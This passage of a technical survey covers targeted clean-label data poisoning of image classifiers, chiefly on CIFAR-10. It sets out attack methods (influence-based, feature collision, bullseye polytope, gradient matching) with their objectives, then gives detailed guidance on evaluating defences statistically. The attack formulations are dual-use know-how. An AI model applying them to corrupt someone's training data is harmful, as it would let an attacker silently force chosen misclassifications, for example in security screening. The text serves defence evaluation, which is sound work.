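# Evaluating Defences Against Data Poisoning Aimed at Individual Samples

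## Targeted poisoning of a single sample and the defences against it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Someone who can get material into a training set, by contributing to a public dataset or leaving images on the web for a crawler to collect, can influence the finished model without access to it. Many such attacks simply make a classifier worse. In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks one input in advance and makes the finished model give it a particular wrong label without changing the model's other predictions. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. The system does well on every routine check and goes into service, then misclassifies one particular bag as safe.

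### The setting

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images (5,000 in each of ten classes) and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker wants a network trained on CIFAR-10 to label a particular photograph of an aeroplane, which is not in the training set, as "bird". The photograph is the target and "bird" is the poison class. The network, which somebody else will train, is the victim model. The attacker can alter 500 of the training images, which are called the poisons. The poisoning rate is their share of the training set, in this case 1%.

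In a clean-label attack, the attacker takes 500 photographs of birds and changes their pixels slightly, so that the label "bird" stays correct. Putting the aeroplane itself into the training set with the label "bird" would probably work, because deep networks can fit almost any training data, but anyone looking through the images would see that it was mislabelled. The perturbation bound is the most that any colour value in a poison may change, so a bound of 8 allows a change of up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Since all the poisons are in one class, a poisoning rate of 1% means that one bird image in ten is a poison.

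Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the clean training data, the network's architecture and the training procedure, in order to measure the strongest threat a defender could face. Geiping and colleagues assume a somewhat less informed attacker, who knows the architecture but not the victim's random initial weights or the random order and cropping of the images. In both papers, the attacker cannot edit the target or control how training runs.

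An attack succeeds only if the victim model gives the target the poison class. If the model labels the aeroplane "ship" instead of "bird", the prediction is wrong but the attack has failed. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds.

### One optimisation problem inside another

Written out for a single target, the attacker's task is

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y_p\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

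The symbols stand for the following.

- $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the $i$-th training image and its label. $N$ is the number of training images, here 50,000, of which the first $P$, here 500, are the poisons.
- $\Delta_i$ is the change the attacker makes to the pixels of image $i$, and $\Delta$ is all these changes together. For a poison, no entry of $\Delta_i$ may exceed the perturbation bound $b$ in size; for every other image $\Delta_i$ is zero.
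- $F(x,\theta)$ is the network's prediction for an image $x$ when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have the values $\theta$.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is small when a prediction agrees with a label and large when it does not.
- $x_t$ is the target and $y_p$ the poison class.
- $\theta(\Delta)$ is the set of weights that training on the altered data produces.

Papers on data poisoning use ε for two different limits on the attacker. Geiping and colleagues use it for the perturbation bound $b$, whereas Xu and colleagues use it for the poisoning rate $P/N$. The same attack can therefore have an ε of 8 in the first sense and 1% in the second.

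The right-hand part of the formula is ordinary training, in which the victim looks for weights that give a low average loss on the 50,000 images, which do not include the aeroplane. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the pixel changes $\Delta$ so that the same weights also give a low loss for the aeroplane with the label "bird". This is hard because $\Delta$ affects the aeroplane's loss only through $\theta(\Delta)$, the weights produced by a complete training run. To improve the poisons step by step, the attacker would have to work out how each pixel shifts the final weights, which means differentiating through thousands of training steps after every adjustment.

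Researchers have solved the problem directly for small models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, but Geiping and colleagues call it intractable for deep networks. Training a deep network from a new random start also leads to different weights, and the poisons have to work on a run that the attacker has never seen. MetaPoison, an earlier attack by several of the same researchers, differentiates through only a couple of training steps at a time and averages over 24 networks. Even so, Geiping and colleagues estimate that it takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

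### Four ways to approximate the problem

Influence-based attacks start from a network whose training has finished, and estimate how its weights would shift if one training image changed slightly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took the estimate from classical statistics. Up to a constant, the effect of a small pixel change in training image $i$ on the target's loss is

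$$-\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is how the pixel change alters the gradient of image $i$'s loss with respect to the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change into a shift of the weights, which is larger in directions where the training loss has little curvature. The first factor is how that shift changes the target's loss. The attacker moves the pixels a small step in the direction with the greatest effect, retrains and repeats. The derivation assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks do not have. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of their network, and altering one of 1,800 training images was enough to flip 57% of the test images they attacked. They had only two classes,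 dogs and fish, so raising the loss on the correct label also made the model favour the wrong one. With ten classes, the attacker would instead have to lower the loss for "bird".

Feature collision works on the network's internal description of an image. The last layer but one of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer separates the classes by drawing a flat boundary through the space of those features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, made a poison $p$ from an ordinary image $x_0$ of the poison class by solving

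$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_0\|^2,$$

where $f$ gives the features and $\beta$ sets how much weight the resemblance to $x_0$ carries. The result looks like a bird, but its features lie almost on top of the aeroplane's. An untouched network would take the poison for an aeroplane. Training with the label "bird" corrects this by turning the boundary until the poison falls on the bird side, and the target, lying right beside it, tends to cross over as well. Shafahi and colleagues measured the turn in their dog-and-fish experiment: 23 degrees on average, from one poison.

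Bullseye polytope deals with an attacker who does not know the victim's feature extractor exactly. A poison that collides with the target in the attacker's own copy may lie some way off in the victim's. An intermediate attack, convex polytope, therefore surrounded the target with several poisons. If a flat boundary puts all the poisons in the bird class, then every point in the region they enclose lands there too. The optimisation had no reason to continue once the target was just inside that region, though, so the target tended to end up near the edge. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, moved it to the middle by requiring that the average of the $k$ poisons' features match the target's:

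$$\min_{p_1,\dots,p_k}\ \frac{\big\|f(x_t)-\tfrac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f(x_t)\|^2},$$

subject to the perturbation bound and averaged over several substitute networks that the attacker trains. To check that centring was what helped, they also tried nine uneven weightings of the poisons; the more even the weights, the better the attack generally did. Fixing the weights has a practical benefit as well, since searching for them took up most of the running time of convex polytope. Anyone testing a defence needs fresh poisons for every target, and Xu and colleagues left convex polytope out of their experiments because one attack took more than an hour.

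Gradient matching leaves features aside and works on the training steps themselves. In each step, training moves the weights along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Geiping and colleagues choose the pixel changes so that the poisons' combined gradient points the same way as the gradient the attacker would like to use, the one for the aeroplane with the label "bird". They minimise

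$$1-\cos\big(g_t,\ g_1+g_2+\dots+g_P\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient for the aeroplane with the label "bird" and $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th poison with its own, correct label. All of these are gradients with respect to the weights $\theta$, which stay fixed at those of one clean, already trained network. When the victim then trains on the poisons as birds, each step also brings the aeroplane closer to "bird". The formula compares directions only, because the sizes of gradients vary enormously in the course of training. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the overall training gradient keeps pointing partly in the attacker's direction, and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step. The "if" is a large one. They align the gradients at a single set of weights, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through many others. In support they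 offer a measurement on ResNet-18, a widely used image network, in which the alignment stayed positive to the end of training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it did not.

### Training from scratch, transfer learning, and where the poisons go

In the running example, the victim trains from scratch, starting with random weights and training the whole network on the poisoned data. In transfer learning, the victim takes a network already trained on other data and adapts it with a smaller set of images, which contains the poisons. The victim can freeze the feature extractor and train only a new last layer, or continue training all the layers, which is called end-to-end transfer learning. Xu and colleagues, for instance, froze a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related 100-class dataset, and trained a new last layer on 250 CIFAR-10 images per class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that makes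 25 poisons instead of 500.

Feature collision and bullseye polytope both rely on the features staying roughly where the attacker put them, which they do when the feature extractor is frozen. When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, the decision boundary hardly rotated. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved back among those of its own class and away from the target's. The attack worked again when they overlaid a faint copy of the target on each poison and used about 50 poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues match features at several layers at once for the same reason. Gradient matching accounts for the weights of every layer from the outset, and Geiping and colleagues designed it for training from scratch. A reported success rate for one of these attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows which layers the victim trained. The term "transfer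 learning" also needs checking, because Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that some early experiments had adapted the network on the same images used to train it originally, which is not what practitioners usually mean by the term.

The 500 poisons can enter the data in two ways. In a replacing attack, the attacker alters 500 of the existing bird images, so the training set keeps its size and class balance, and 49,500 clean images remain. In an adding attack, the attacker adds 500 poisons to the 50,000 clean images, making 50,500 images and a poisoning rate of 0.99%. Adding is the more realistic assumption, since an outsider rarely controls the existing images in someone else's dataset. Xu and colleagues nonetheless use replacement, as does most earlier work on targeted attacks. They point out that this makes the attacker's job easier,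 because there is less clean data to counteract the poisons and the poisoning rate is slightly higher.

### How the attack differs from its relatives

Three other attacks on classifiers are easy to confuse with this one.

| Attack | Alters the training data | Alters the input at test time | Predictions that go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | No | One sample chosen in advance |
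| Backdoor | Yes | Yes, by adding a trigger | Any input that carries the trigger |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Yes | No | As many as possible |
| Adversarial example | No | Yes | The altered input |

Backdoors are the attacks most easily confused with single-sample poisoning, because they too leave the model's ordinary behaviour intact. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, describe a traffic-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a yellow sticker, which is the trigger. The attacker has to put the trigger on training images and later on the real sign, but does not have to choose the sign in advance. In the running example, by contrast, nobody alters the aeroplane photograph. The number of targets is a less important difference. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that an attack without a trigger could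 also aim at a group of images, and Aghakhani and colleagues extended theirs to many views of the same car. The trigger also matters for measurement, since how well a backdoor works depends largely on the trigger and much less on the sample that carries it. Xu and colleagues leave backdoors out of their study of single samples for this reason.

An adversarial example is a test image with small changes that cause a trained model to misclassify it, even though the model itself has not been tampered with. It is useless to an attacker who cannot change the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer that wants an organisation's spam filter to catch a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but it can add to the filter's training data by emailing people inside the organisation.

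### Why test accuracy does not reveal the attack

A victim can detect indiscriminate poisoning by measuring accuracy on a trusted set of images and seeing that it has dropped. A targeted attack barely changes accuracy. If the aeroplane were one of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a successful attack would lower test accuracy by 0.01 of a percentage point. The poisons may also change other predictions, but not many. Over 1,099 attacks on their dog-and-fish classifier, Shafahi and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 99.5% by 0.2 percentage points on average and by 0.4 at worst. When Aghakhani and colleagues increased the number of poisons from three to ten in a set of 500 images used for transfer learning, the attack's success rate doubled, while accuracy on clean test images fell from 91.92% to 91.60%.

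A defender normally has no version of the model trained without the poisons to compare against. Checking individual errors also helps little, because a classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies about 800 of the 10,000 test images anyway. One more misclassified aeroplane does not stand out, and the target may not even be in the test set. Test accuracy is also not enough to judge a defence, since a defended model may keep its accuracy and still assign the target to the poison class. Whoever tests a defence therefore has to simulate the attack by choosing targets, making poisons for them, training victim models with the defence in place, and checking what those models predict for the targets. The attack success rate that remains is called the residual success.

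### Four families of defence

Cinà and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Their example of a defence after training reconstructs the trigger from the finished model, but a targeted attack has no trigger. Defences against attacks on a single target fall into four families.

- Removing suspected poisons: the defender looks for training images that do not fit in with others of their label, usually by comparing features, and deletes them before training.
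- Changing the images: the defender crops, blends, adds noise to or otherwise reworks the training images, so that the attacker's finely tuned pixel changes lose their effect.
- Changing the training: the defender alters the learning procedure so that no small group of images can move the weights very far, for instance by capping the size of each image's gradient.
- Voting among models: the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the majority label, so that any one poison can affect at most one vote.

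All four require the defender to hold the training data and control the training. A company that hands its training to an outside contractor, or downloads a finished model, has to rely on somebody else to apply them. Cinà and colleagues caution that, at the time of their survey, the evidence came mostly from attacks made without any knowledge of the defence. Very few researchers had tried adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the poisons to get past it.

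## How attack success is measured across targets and retrained models

Testers can learn little about a defence from one simulated attack. The chosen target, such as an aeroplane photograph that the attacker wants classified as a bird, may be unusually easy or hard to attack, and the same poisons may work in one training run and fail in the next. Testers therefore attack several targets, train several victim models for each, and average the results. The figure they report depends on how they select targets, what they count as a success, and how many independent trials they run, which is often fewer than it appears.

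### The procedure, step by step

Geiping and colleagues describe a procedure for comparing attacks, and testing a defence adds one step. In the running example, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Draw a target at random from the test images (the aeroplane), a poison class at random from the other nine ("bird"), and 500 training images of that class to alter.
2. Make one set of poisons for this pair of target and poison class.
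3. Train several victim models on the poisoned data, each with a different random seed. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the images and the random crops and flips.
4. Count the models that label the aeroplane "bird" and divide by the number of models. This is the success rate for one target.
5. Do the same for the other targets and average their rates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on the same poisoned datasets with the defence in place. The average is now the residual success.

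Reusing the poisons in step 6 simulates an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. To simulate an adaptive attack, the tester has to return to step 2 and make new poisons that take the defence into account.

Geiping and colleagues draw ten pairs and train eight victim models for each on CIFAR-10, so every figure is based on 80 networks. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, they train one model per pair because each run takes so much computation. They draw the pairs at random because earlier papers had mostly chosen them by hand. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, most of the original tests of feature collision tried to turn aeroplanes into frogs, and all those of convex polytope tried to turn frogs into ships. The two papers used 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always with the same pre-trained networks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues drew the class pairs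 at random, the success rates changed greatly. Their own benchmark uses 100 trials per experiment, each with a new target and poison class, except in the setting that needs the most computation, where it uses 25.

Ten randomly drawn targets can still be unbalanced. In the gradient-matching paper, three of the ten CIFAR-10 targets are cars, two are frogs and two are aeroplanes, while none are birds, deer, horses or ships. Geiping and colleagues use the same ten pairs for every attack they compare, and they tuned their own attack on a different set. They also advise other researchers to draw new pairs, preferably more than ten, since a method can end up fitted to ten particular photographs. Defences can be overfitted too, because setting a filter's threshold on the targets that later appear in the results makes the filter look better than it is.

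In 2017, Koh and Liang's clean dog-and-fish classifier got 591 of 600 test images right. They attacked all 591, each with its own altered training set, so they did not need to sample targets. Altering one training image flipped 57% of the targets, altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. They also did not need several seeds, because retraining only the top layer amounts to fitting a logistic regression, which has a single best solution that every run should approach. Xu and colleagues also run one trial per attack in transfer learning, where the starting point hardly varies, but eight when they train from scratch. Training from scratch takes at least one full run per target, so most laboratories cannot attack the whole test set.

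### The poison class or any wrong label

Geiping and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both count an attack as successful only if the model assigns the target to the poison class, so an aeroplane labelled "ship" is a failure unless "ship" is the poison class. Counting every wrong label would give a higher rate because, as Geiping and colleagues observed, a model usually starts to misclassify the target before it consistently predicts the poison class. The two criteria are equivalent when there are only two classes, as in the dog-and-fish experiments.

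Strict and lenient measures of success can give very different results, as one experiment in the gradient-matching paper shows. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing how, and ran the training five times for one target. The poison class was among the model's five highest-ranked labels in all five runs, but it came first in only one. They call the attack "measurably effective", which is fair because the poisons clearly shifted the ranking, but the attack success rate as defined here is one in five.

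The strict count, which includes only predictions of the poison class, can overstate how well a defence works. Suppose that eight out of eight models label a photograph of an aeroplane as a bird, the poison class, without a defence, and eight out of eight label it as a ship with the defence. The residual success is zero, but every model still misclassifies the photograph. It is better to report three numbers for each target: how many models gave the poison class, how many gave the correct label and how many gave some other label. The third number is always zero when there are only two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe" in luggage screening, but with ten classes it shows how often the defence merely replaced one error with another.

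### Targets that a clean model already gets wrong

Even a model trained on unpoisoned data may label a blurry dog "cat", and a tester who counts that mistake as a successful attack overstates the attack's effect. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on backdoors that work by changing labels, measured the background rate of such mistakes by applying the trigger to test images and showing them to models trained on clean labels. Those models classified 6.1% of dogs as "cat" but only 0.1% of trucks as "deer". An attack success rate of 6% would therefore indicate a real effect for trucks labelled "deer" but not for dogs labelled "cat".

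When targets and poison classes are paired at random, a clean model rarely predicts the poison class already. A classifier with 92% accuracy misclassifies 8% of images, and those errors are spread over nine wrong labels, so this background rate averages just under 1% per pair. The rate is much higher when the targets include many images that the model tends to misclassify. Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with each of the nine possible poison classes, 9,000 pairs in all, and half of those images were the ones that clean models most often misclassified. Before comparing poison classes, they removed 1,135 pairs (12.6%) because the clean model already predicted the poison class.

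Leaving such pairs in slightly raises the measured success rate of a strong attack, but greatly inflates the rate measured under a good defence. If the attack succeeds on 80% of the 7,865 remaining pairs, counting the other 1,135 as successes raises the rate to 82.5%. If a defence reduces the rate on the 7,865 to 5%, while the other 1,135 keep the label they would have had anyway, the measured rate is 17%, and most of those apparent successes have nothing to do with poisoning.

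Screening needs more than one clean network, because networks trained from different seeds label a borderline photograph differently. The count of 1,135 implies that Xu and colleagues used more than one, since a single network gives each image one label and could rule out at most 1,000 pairs. In their transfer-learning experiments they were stricter and kept only targets that every clean training run classified correctly at the end. Either rule is defensible as long as the tester applies it before looking at any attack results and uses the same list of targets with and without the defence. Screening also slightly changes what the test measures, because it removes targets that were already close to being misclassified, so a paper should report how many it removed.

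The alternative is to keep every pair and report the background rate next to the attack success rate. The tester should then also run the defence on clean data, because the defence itself may raise the background rate. For example, a defence that deletes a fifth of the training images may make the model confuse more dogs with cats.

### How much twenty trials can show

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that uses a few verified examples to look for poisons, with 20 trials per setting, each on a different pair of target and training images. Experiments of this size are common in a field where every trial requires training a network, and their limits are easy to calculate.

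Take the best possible outcome, no successes in 20 trials. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{20}$. The upper end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/20}\approx 0.168.$$

The data are therefore compatible with an attack that still works about 17% of the time. The tester would need 72 trials without a success to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1%.

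This calculation is the Clopper–Pearson interval for the special case of no successes. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, fails here because it gives an interval of zero width when $\hat p=0$, which would mean that 20 trials had proved the defence perfect. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve, and 20 is a small sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same argument about tests of language models. In one of its comparisons, with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For success-or-failure data, it describes the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which both give sensible answers at 0% and 100%.

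Schwarzschild and colleagues handled the same difficulty with a rule of thumb. Their error bars are one standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, but with fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures they replace $\hat p$ with one half. This gives the largest possible standard error, which is 5 percentage points for 100 trials. The rule gives conservative widths, though one standard error either way covers only about two-thirds of the probability.

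Comparing two success rates is harder still. In the experiment by Han and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 images in 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in 6 of 20 trials (30%) without a defence and in 2 of 20 (10%) with their filter. The success rate fell by two-thirds, but the 95% intervals, 12% to 54% and 1% to 32%, overlap widely. By Fisher's exact test, if the eight successes were divided at random between two groups of 20 trials, the split would be at least as uneven as six and two 24% of the time ($p\approx0.24$), well above the usual threshold of 5%. In the same setting, another defence appeared to raise the success rate from 6 of 20 to 10 of 20, but that difference is not significant either ($p\approx0.33$).

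The filter may have had an effect, but twenty trials are too few to rule out luck as the explanation for a fall from 30% to 10%. By the usual approximation, an experiment with separate targets for the two conditions would need about 62 targets per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall.

### Testing the same targets with and without the defence

A tester can compare results more precisely by using the same targets with and without the defence, because the differences between targets then cancel out. Targets that the attack captures in both conditions, or in neither, carry no information about the defence's effect. If the defence had no effect, each remaining target should be equally likely to change in either direction, which is the null hypothesis of the exact form of McNemar's test.

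For a fall from 6 to 2 successes, the result depends on whether the two remaining successes are among the original six:

| Targets the defence saved | Targets captured only with the defence | Two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.29 |

Even in the most favourable case, with four changes in the same direction, the probability is $2\times(1/2)^4=0.125$. If a paper publishes only the two averages, readers cannot tell which row applies. A list of outcomes by target would show this and take little space.

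The same arithmetic sets a minimum strength for the undefended attack. Six changes, all in the same direction, give $p=0.031$, while five give $p=0.063$. If the attack captures only six of 20 targets without the defence, the defence has to save all six to pass the 5% threshold. In one setting tested by Han and colleagues, feature collision captured 3 of 20 targets without any defence. A perfect defence would reach only $p=0.25$, so a fall to 0% in that setting is very weak evidence. A tester should first find conditions under which the attack works most of the time.

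Schwarzschild and colleagues fix the random choice of targets in their benchmark so that every attack is tested on the same ones, and Geiping and colleagues reuse their seeds for the same purpose. Fixing the victim model's seed as well has limited use, because once a filter has removed some images, training goes through the rest in a different order. The runs with and without the filter soon share little beyond their initial weights.

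### Why eight retrainings are not eight trials

A tester with 20 targets might train eight victim models for each and report a success rate over 160 runs. These provide less than eight times as much evidence as 20 runs, one per target, because runs on the same target are not independent. The attack tends to succeed in all eight runs on an easy target and in none on a hard one, so after the first two or three runs on a target, the rest add little information.

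The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let there be $n$ targets and $m$ retrainings on each, and let the overall success rate be $p$. Each run counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and so has variance $p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs on the same target. It is 0 if every target has the same chance of being captured, and 1 if every target is either always captured or never. Two runs on the same target then have covariance $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The average over one target's $m$ runs contains $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

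$$\frac{m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)}{m^2}=\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

Averaging over $n$ independent targets divides this by $n$. A sample of $N$ fully independent trials would have variance $p(1-p)/N$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent trials that the experiment is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 targets, eight retrainings and a correlation of 0.6, this is $160/(1+7\times0.6)=160/5.2\approx31$. More retraining hardly helps. However many models the tester trains for each target, the result can never be worth more than $n/\rho$, here 33 trials. The same 160 networks go much further when the tester spreads them over more targets:

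| Targets | Retrainings per target | Networks trained | Worth in independent trials ($\rho=0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 8 | 160 | 31 |
| 40 | 4 | 160 | 57 |
| 80 | 2 | 160 | 100 |
| 160 | 1 | 160 | 160 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for gradient matching. When Xu and colleagues attacked photographs of ships, the least effective poison class succeeded 67% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across individual ships. Using $0.38^2$ as the variance in the formula for one target's average, with $p=0.67$ and $m=8$, gives a correlation of 0.60. For aeroplanes, with an average of 57% and a standard deviation of 42 points, the correlation is about 0.7. It is lower where nearly every attack succeeds, and a defence could also change it, so it is best to estimate it from the experiment being analysed.

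Geiping and colleagues avoid treating all runs as independent by computing a success rate for each target and then taking the standard error over the ten rates. A version of their attack that does not prepare the poisons for random cropping succeeded in 32.5% of 80 runs against victims that crop their images. Treating those runs as independent would give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points, but they report 12.3. This implies a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between runs on the same target, which makes the 80 runs equivalent to about 15 independent trials. In another experiment, they put the bullseye polytope objective into their own framework and trained ResNet-18 from scratch on the poisons. The attack succeeded in three of 80 runs (3.75%), with a standard error of 3.56 points. The standard error can be that large only if all three successes were on the same target, so one of the ten photographs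 was sometimes vulnerable, and the risk was not a uniform 4%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for the same correction. It was written for language-model tests in which several questions refer to one passage of text. Here the passages are targets and the questions are retrainings:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i<j}d_{ti}\,d_{tj}},$$

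where SE is the standard error that treats all $N$ runs as independent, and $d_{ti}$ is the outcome of run $i$ on target $t$ (1 or 0) minus the overall success rate. The sum takes in every pair of runs on the same target once. Whenever two runs on one target both come out above the average, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. If every target has the same number of runs, the result is the same as taking the standard error over the targets' own rates. The formula also covers designs like that of Xu and colleagues, where one photograph appears with nine different poison classes. Those nine pairs share a target, so they belong in one cluster.

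*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that even clustered intervals based on the central limit theorem miss the true value too often in small samples, and ten targets is a small sample. The tester can avoid these intervals in the most important comparison, between success rates with and without the defence. For each target, the tester computes the difference between the two rates. If the attack succeeds in 8 of 8 runs without the defence and 2 of 8 with it, the difference is 0.75. If the defence did nothing, each rate could equally well have come from either condition. The tester therefore randomly swaps or keeps the two rates for each of the 20 targets, repeats this many thousands of times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the one observed. With one model per target and condition, this is McNemar's test again. With eight, it uses all the runs but still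 treats each target as one observation.

A target tested with and without a defence forms a pair, and paired experiments in other fields raise the same problem. *At What Level Should One Cluster Standard Errors* (2019) re-estimated 294 regressions from four published studies, which had treated the two members of each pair as separate clusters when calculating standard errors. It found significant effects in 74 of the regressions when it clustered standard errors by pair.

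How many models to train per target depends on how much computation a new target requires. If making a set of poisons takes as much computation as $k$ training runs, about $\sqrt{k(1-\rho)/\rho}$ retrainings per target, with a minimum of one, give the most precise result for a fixed amount of computation. MetaPoison needs 8,893 passes through the data to make its poisons, equal to some 222 training runs of 40 passes each, so with a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$ the best number of retrainings is about 12. Geiping and colleagues estimate that gradient matching needs only around one pass to make its poisons, so a tester using it should nearly always prefer a new target to another retraining. Training several models for a few targets is still worthwhile, because otherwise the tester cannot estimate the correlation or tell an attack that works half the time on every target from one that always works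 on half of them.

### What to report beside the attack success rate

A defence can reduce attack success to zero by deleting the entire training set. Less extreme versions of this are common enough that evaluations need to report several other figures alongside the attack success rate.

The first measure is clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary test images after training with the defence. It should also be measured after running the defence on unpoisoned data, because that is what most users will have most of the time. Accuracy by class is useful too, because a filter that removes many bird images may barely change overall accuracy while ruining the model's ability to recognise birds.

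An evaluation of a defence that removes images should state how many it removed and how many of those were poisons. Han and colleagues give both counts, since two filters can reach the same residual attack success while one discards over twenty times as many images as the other. The counts also show whether the filter works as its designers think. If the success rate falls but nearly all the poisons remain in the data, something other than the removal of poisons must be lowering it.

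A fall in attack success may come from the training procedure rather than the defence. Many defences come with their own training code, which may use a different learning rate, number of passes through the data or cropping, and any of these can weaken an attack. A defence should therefore be compared with its own training code run with the protective step switched off. Han and colleagues tested Deep k-NN, a filter that deletes images whose label disagrees with those of their nearest neighbours, against gradient matching with a perturbation bound of 8. The filter removed about 205 of the 50,000 training images, and only 19 of these were among the 500 poisons. Yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%. Removing 205 images should not lower accuracy by five points. A difference in training would explain both falls, but the paper reports no run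 with the filter switched off, so the cause remains unknown.

The other control is to delete images at random. Randomly deleting 40% of the training set removes about 40% of the poisons, and an attack that succeeded with 500 poisons may fail with 300. Only the filter's improvement over random deletion should count in its favour. In the same test, EPIC, a defence that drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, removed 19,405 images, of which 58 were poisons. Deleting the same number at random would have removed about 194 poisons. The random control should delete as many images from each class as the filter did. All the poisons in the running example are birds, so deleting 1,000 random images from the whole training set removes about ten poisons, while deleting 1,000 random birds removes about 100.

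A complete test of a filter therefore consists of the following runs. They all use the same training code, and those with poisons also use the same targets.

| Training data | Filter | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | Ordinary accuracy, and which targets to screen out |
| Clean | On | The cost in accuracy when nobody attacks, and the defended background rate |
| Poisoned | Off | Attack success without the defence |
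| Poisoned | Random deletion, matched by class and number | The effect of having fewer images and fewer poisons |
| Poisoned | On | Residual success |

Defences that alter the images or the training rule remove no data, so the row for random deletion does not apply to them. The run with the protective step switched off matters just as much for them, because they consist entirely of changes to training.

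An evaluation should report how much computation a defence needs relative to ordinary training on the same hardware, because this affects who can use the defence and how well anybody can test it. A defence that doubles the training time halves the number of targets a tester can cover in a given amount of computing time. The training setting matters even more. Xu and colleagues report that experiments that trained a network from scratch took up to 1 hour 40 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 3 hours 10 minutes on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 60 to 72 seconds in transfer learning. Testing a large sample of targets is therefore much faster in transfer learning than in training from scratch.

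## How the attacker's strength and the training setup change the result

Even without a defence, the same attack can succeed on nearly every target in one lab and almost none in another. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed how large these differences are by rebuilding published attacks in a common framework and changing one part of each experiment at a time. They then set standard conditions for comparing attacks, creating a benchmark that Xu and colleagues and Han and colleagues still build on.

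### Small changes to the original experiments

Under conditions close to those of the original papers, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials and convex polytope in 88%. Those conditions suited the attacker, partly because the victim models were trained without the random crops and flips that are now routine. The attacks could also make large changes to images. Convex polytope could change each colour value by up to 25.5. Feature collision had no fixed limit, so it made one photograph of a cat unrecognisable. The table shows how the two attacks performed when Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one condition.

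| Change to the original experiment | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Random crops and flips during training | 51% | 19% |
| Victim's architecture differs from the attacker's | 4% | 16% |
| Feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10 | 16% | 100% |
| Target photograph flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

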